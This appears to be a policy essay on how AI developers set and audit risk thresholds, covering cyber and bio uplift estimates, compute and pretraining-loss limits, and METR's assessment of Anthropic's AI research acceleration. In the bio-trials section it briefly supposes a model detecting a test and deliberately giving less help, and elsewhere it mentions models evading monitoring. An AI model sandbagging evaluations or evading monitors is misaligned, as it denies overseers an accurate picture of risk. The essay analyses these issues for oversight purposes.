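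Since some models have already passed this threshold, developers also need higher ones. Anterola and colleagues suggest separate levels for finding vulnerabilities without human help and for carrying out whole attacks on well-defended targets. AI systems have found large numbers of real vulnerabilities in open-source software, so they have reached the first level for that kind of target.

### Why biology gave no number

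Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but got no usable threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of completing each stage given success in the earlier ones. For cybercrime, researchers can use records of real incidents to correct a bad estimate of N, P or h. For sophisticated biological attacks, N is effectively zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is a hypothetical number of casualties. Experts can still estimate these values, but they have no data to test their estimates against.

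Each available test covers only part of the problem. Models score so well on a written test of planning that it no longer distinguishes between them. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology, compared with 22% for human experts. Neither test measures whether someone could carry out the physical work.

Anthropic's trials come closer because they measure how much better people plan the whole process with a model's help. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of its preset limit of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the published results had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A model could also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

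The paper describes the threshold it would set if better evidence existed. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, and many computer simulations would combine their estimates. The threshold would be crossed if, in at least a tenth of the simulations, AI raised the chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, such as two. The increase would also have to come mainly from the stages that now stop most attackers: obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it.

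Even that threshold would limit a ratio, not an amount of harm. Raising the chance of success from one in a million to two in a million doubles it, and so does raising it from 10% to 20%. Somebody would still need values for the number of attempts and the casualties to compare the result with SB 53's limit of 50 deaths.

### A limit on the speed of AI progress

For AI systems that do AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a minimum that all three companies' wording already implies. They don't estimate harm, because nothing comparable has happened before. The minimum they arrive at is progress at five times the trend rate or faster for at least three months. Three months at five times the trend rate adds a year of extra progress, the same as a year at Anthropic's double speed.

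Progress is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a company's model improves on an earlier one by C points over t years, the rate of improvement is C/t. The company crosses the threshold when this rate is at least five times its earlier trend and the two models are at least three months apart.

The paper applies this to Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when Anthropic released it 134 days earlier, which gives a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the rate between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16.4 points a year, and well below the threshold of five times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

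An outsider can repeat this calculation in a minute, which is an advantage over the threshold "substantially accelerating". The result depends on four scores that the researchers read, somewhat imprecisely, from Anthropic's document. If each score were off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4, so the conclusion would still hold. But Anthropic chose the benchmarks in its version of the index, and an auditor would want to calculate the scores independently.

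A company could also stay below the threshold by delaying a release. If it made just enough progress in 134 days to reach a ratio of five, then waited another 30 days to release the model, the ratio would be 4.1. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date on which a model became available inside the company, but companies don't always publish it. The threshold is also crossed late, because the measured jump happened before the new model could help with research. And it can't be used to tell whether the jump came from AI or from buying more computers, though Anterola and colleagues argue that a jump of this size calls for more safety work whatever its cause.

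OpenAI's fivefold condition is part of its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. In May 2026 a critic objected that it would take effect far too late. If "several months" means six, progress at five times the 2024 rate would add up to two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate before the condition was met. The critic also doubted that anyone could measure it, because even the best estimates of how fast training methods improve have upper limits about three times their lower limits. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection.

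The critic proposed halting development once an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has reached two months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines the time horizon as how long humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference accepts.

This threshold has a unit and a number, and it specifies who should decide. But measuring it requires a test with tasks that take people months. Anterola and colleagues warn that by May 2026 METR's existing test contained only a few tasks that frontier models couldn't complete, which made its results less reliable. If evaluators have to extrapolate from shorter tasks, the critic's number will be as open to dispute as OpenAI's. The demand for an outside evaluator applies whichever test is used. OpenAI's report on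 GPT-5.5 describes outside evaluations of biological and cyber risks, but none of self-improvement.

### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easier to measure than ability. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. An auditor with the training records can check this figure without testing the model's abilities.

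SB 53 sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply there notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

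According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs had advanced the frontier. Much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, so a rule based only on compute can miss capable models. McCandlish added that, because of this threshold, the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

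Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. This would cover more models, but better algorithms would weaken it in the same way. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need less than 10^25 after about three and a half years. A legislature that sets a compute threshold therefore has to revise it regularly or combine it with a measure of ability.

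A compute threshold still works as a first filter, because a regulator can apply it before anyone has trained the model, but it is much weaker as a limit on danger. backslashN worries that if developers can train a frontier model with little compute, international agreements that monitor only the largest computing clusters will also miss dangerous work.

### Pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. This measure includes improvements in algorithms. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average over a text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.7 means the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing between two equally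 likely tokens every time.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full OpenAI's proposal for common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The proposal specifies neither the first limit nor the milestone, so it is still only a plan for a stated bound.

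OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about eleven months at the old pace and less than seven weeks at the new one. At the new pace, a measurement error of 0.01 would equal more than three weeks of progress, so developers would have to agree on very exact test conditions.

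They would also have to agree on a unit for measuring loss. Different companies' models divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's use many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. A rule against loss below 0.6 per token would stop only the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment isn't hard. A harder problem for outsiders is that the test data come from OpenAI's private code. An independent body would need its own text that no developer has trained on.

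In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own figures, calls loss an excellent research tool but considers it a poor basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes three objections.

The first objection is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that in OpenAI's figures the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

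Kaplan also warns that a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Davidmanheim agrees, but thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also points out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Progress might then jump when the limit is lifted.

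Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but are harder to measure. An outsider could check limits on them only if each had its own test, number and decision rule.

Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms improve. Evaluators could sensibly use it as an early warning, running more tests after a sharp drop and before the developer goes on to reinforcement learning. A high loss shouldn't exempt a developer from testing, because that exemption would have covered o3.

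### The case for qualitative thresholds

The failures of these numbers give companies a fair argument for setting some thresholds in words, because readers can take a number to reflect knowledge that nobody has. The $67.9 billion figure is given to three digits, but the cybercrime estimate behind it could be five times too high. Anterola and colleagues state their assumptions clearly, but anyone who quotes the figure without them will mislead people.

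Exact limits can also produce arbitrary results. Anthropic's trial result of 1.97 fell below its limit of 2, but a small trial can't distinguish a true factor of 1.97 from one of 2.03. And tests become less useful as models improve. Frontier models now solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so a threshold tied to a Cybench score would soon either cover every new model or fail to separate models that differ in important ways.

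Qualitative thresholds let developers act on incomplete evidence. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biology but applied the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 and its threshold for known weapons. If the companies had waited for statistically significant results, they might have released both models with weaker safeguards.

The same freedom also lets a company decide not to act. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. They accept that some discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain. But when a company writes the threshold, interprets it and judges its own model, outsiders have no result they could use to prove the company wrong.

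Outsiders can check a threshold even if it is written in words. Stelling and colleagues ask for measurable conditions, which can be quantitative or qualitative. For biology, a developer could give the full records of its trials to five outside specialists and apply stronger safeguards unless at least four of them conclude that the model gives novices no significant help. The specialists would still have to judge what is significant, but anyone could check who they were, what they saw and how they voted. If the evidence was too weak to convince four of them, the safeguards would apply.

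## Auditing a numeric threshold for AI-driven research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached its threshold for AI-driven research, a doubling of the pace at which its models improve. Five days earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR had published its own estimate of that pace, with a main figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate.

### What the policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives two ways to reach the threshold, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of progress across models and has three conditions:

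- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling, meaning "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or compute.
- It must seem likely that continuing the trend would produce even greater acceleration.

The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, and the two can differ widely. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. Neither figure shows that models improve twice as fast, because an experiment that takes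 an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

The definition doesn't specify an index of progress, how large a "substantial" part is, or what follows if the margin of error around an estimate includes two. It also uses two baselines: the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has observed without much help from AI, and the pace it would expect today without that help. Anthropic can look up the first but would have to estimate the second, since nobody can observe it.

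### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covered February to July, rated the risk from automated research as low. According to a commentary by ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating was less confident than before, partly because models had saturated the company's best task-based tests. The public version of the report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

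*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

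Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November, it warned investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, stated that the company had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

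Both statements can be true because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the company's rate of progress. Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, so it does not meet the threshold by the first route. The second route also counts expected progress. If progress now runs at 1.9 times the baseline and the company forecasts 2.3 times for next year (an invented figure), the company has met the threshold even though no existing model has.

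### How METR measured the pace

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They did not request or receive access to the models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

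The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the slope of the scores from March 2024 to October 2025 with the slope since then. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives a recent slope of about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 puts the earlier slope at about 15. A trend over many models is steadier than the two-point comparison described earlier, which gave 2.7 for Mythos Preview.

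| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's recent estimate, before METR added newer internal models | About 1.7 |
| dprkay's lines, allowing a one-time jump | 1.63 or 1.69 |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

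That assumption matters because ability has no natural unit, so whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the scale used. Suppose three models, released a year apart, solve 50%, 70% and 90% of a benchmark's tasks. Progress is steady when measured in percentage points. On another common scale, the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks, the second year's progress is 1.6 times the first year's.

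METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The threshold concerns Anthropic's own progress, so 1.9 is the more relevant figure, but the gap between the two is a reason to doubt that 1.9 is precise.

The estimate of about 1.7 comes from a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that readers who saw only the public models could still explain the scores with a single jump when Mythos appeared. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. dprkay's lines combine a jump at Mythos with a steeper slope afterward.

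METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

### Three decision rules for the same estimate

Anthropic could compare METR's main estimate with the limit of two in at least three ways. The last column shows how high the estimate would have to be to trigger each rule, assuming the interval keeps the same proportions.

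| Anthropic has crossed the threshold if | Figure | Result | Estimate that triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | Not crossed | 2.0 |
| the lower end of the interval is at least 2 | 1.5 | Not crossed | About 2.5 |
| the upper end of the interval is at least 2 | 2.8 | Crossed | About 1.4 |

The choice of rule therefore moves the effective threshold between 1.4 and 2.5, which matters more than the difference between 1.9 and 2. The right choice depends on whether acting too early or too late is worse. The upper end suits a response whose burden is small compared with the harm of acting late, such as keeping better records of what AI systems do inside the company. Someone who wanted crossing the threshold to stop development might choose the best estimate or the lower end, accepting a later trigger in return for fewer false alarms.

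Anthropic's planned response is closer to the first kind. Zinner says Anthropic plans to record critical development activity, use AI to look for insider threats from people and AI systems, and assess alignment systematically. The policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to taking those on its own. This favours using the upper end, and under that rule METR's figures would have triggered the response even without a forecast.

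### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Even if the pace were above two, the condition about its cause would still need to be checked. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

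Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a reason to buy more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If effective labour and compute both double, progress doubles, but if only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 1.46. A critic could attribute the rest of the gain to compute, though a defender could reply that the company bought the compute because of AI.

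*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers large-scale reasoning training as another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to explain the change. The same effect might have reached Anthropic later. If so, Anthropic could observe a doubling that AI-driven research did little to cause.

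The acceleration factor also depends on how much of the speedup AI caused. If METR's 80% is right, about 0.18 of the extra 0.9 in the pace would have come without AI, so today's pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old one. Relative to that baseline, the acceleration is 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. METR's measurement uses the historical baseline and the policy mentions both, so two careful auditors could report 1.9 and 1.6 from the same data.

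Cotra (2026) nevertheless concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published before the 10 November filing, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The policy requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, and a share somewhat below half could be enough.

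### What outsiders can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

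Outsiders can still repeat part of the analysis. dprkay drew new trend lines through the points on METR's public chart, and nostalgebraist found the change in Anthropic's slope in the public version of the index. Anyone can also compare the policy's wording with the filing. But outsiders can't check the internal models' scores or the evidence behind the 80%. One Anthropic researcher preferred an explanation that appears in the report only as a redacted "non-AI factor", so readers can't compare it with METR's.

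Readers therefore have to trust METR more than METR considers ideal. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

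The 10 November determination is harder to check than METR's estimate because it rests on forecasts that Anthropic has not published. The company did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Because it gave no date, no later measurement can refute its expectation.

However, there is good reason to allow expectations, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in time. Measurement may also become less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

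### What the number achieved

METR could criticise Anthropic precisely because the company had published a number. Anthropic had written "not yet by a factor of 2", METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures, and readers could see how close the two were. If the policy had required action only when AI "substantially" accelerated progress, as Google DeepMind's does, METR would have had no comparable figure to test. The disagreements were also more useful with a number, because dprkay, Tadepalli and others could argue about slopes, baselines and how much each cause contributed.

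In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. In its earlier review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

But a numeric threshold can also delay action. In August Anthropic described its research as "significantly faster" because of AI, and a threshold worded that way would have applied at once. Because the threshold was instead a factor of two, the company could report that it was still below it, based on a central estimate that was barely under two. When Anthropic did declare the threshold met, it relied on an expectation and did not publish a figure above two.

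Anthropic could make the threshold much easier to audit by naming the index, the baseline period and the decision rule. For example, it could estimate the ratio of the AECI slope to the slope from March 2024 to October 2025, and count the threshold as crossed once the upper end of an outside evaluator's 95% interval for that ratio reaches two. If it also wants to act on forecasts, it could publish each one with a number and a date, such as a slope of at least 31 points a year over the next six months, so that readers can later check whether it was right.
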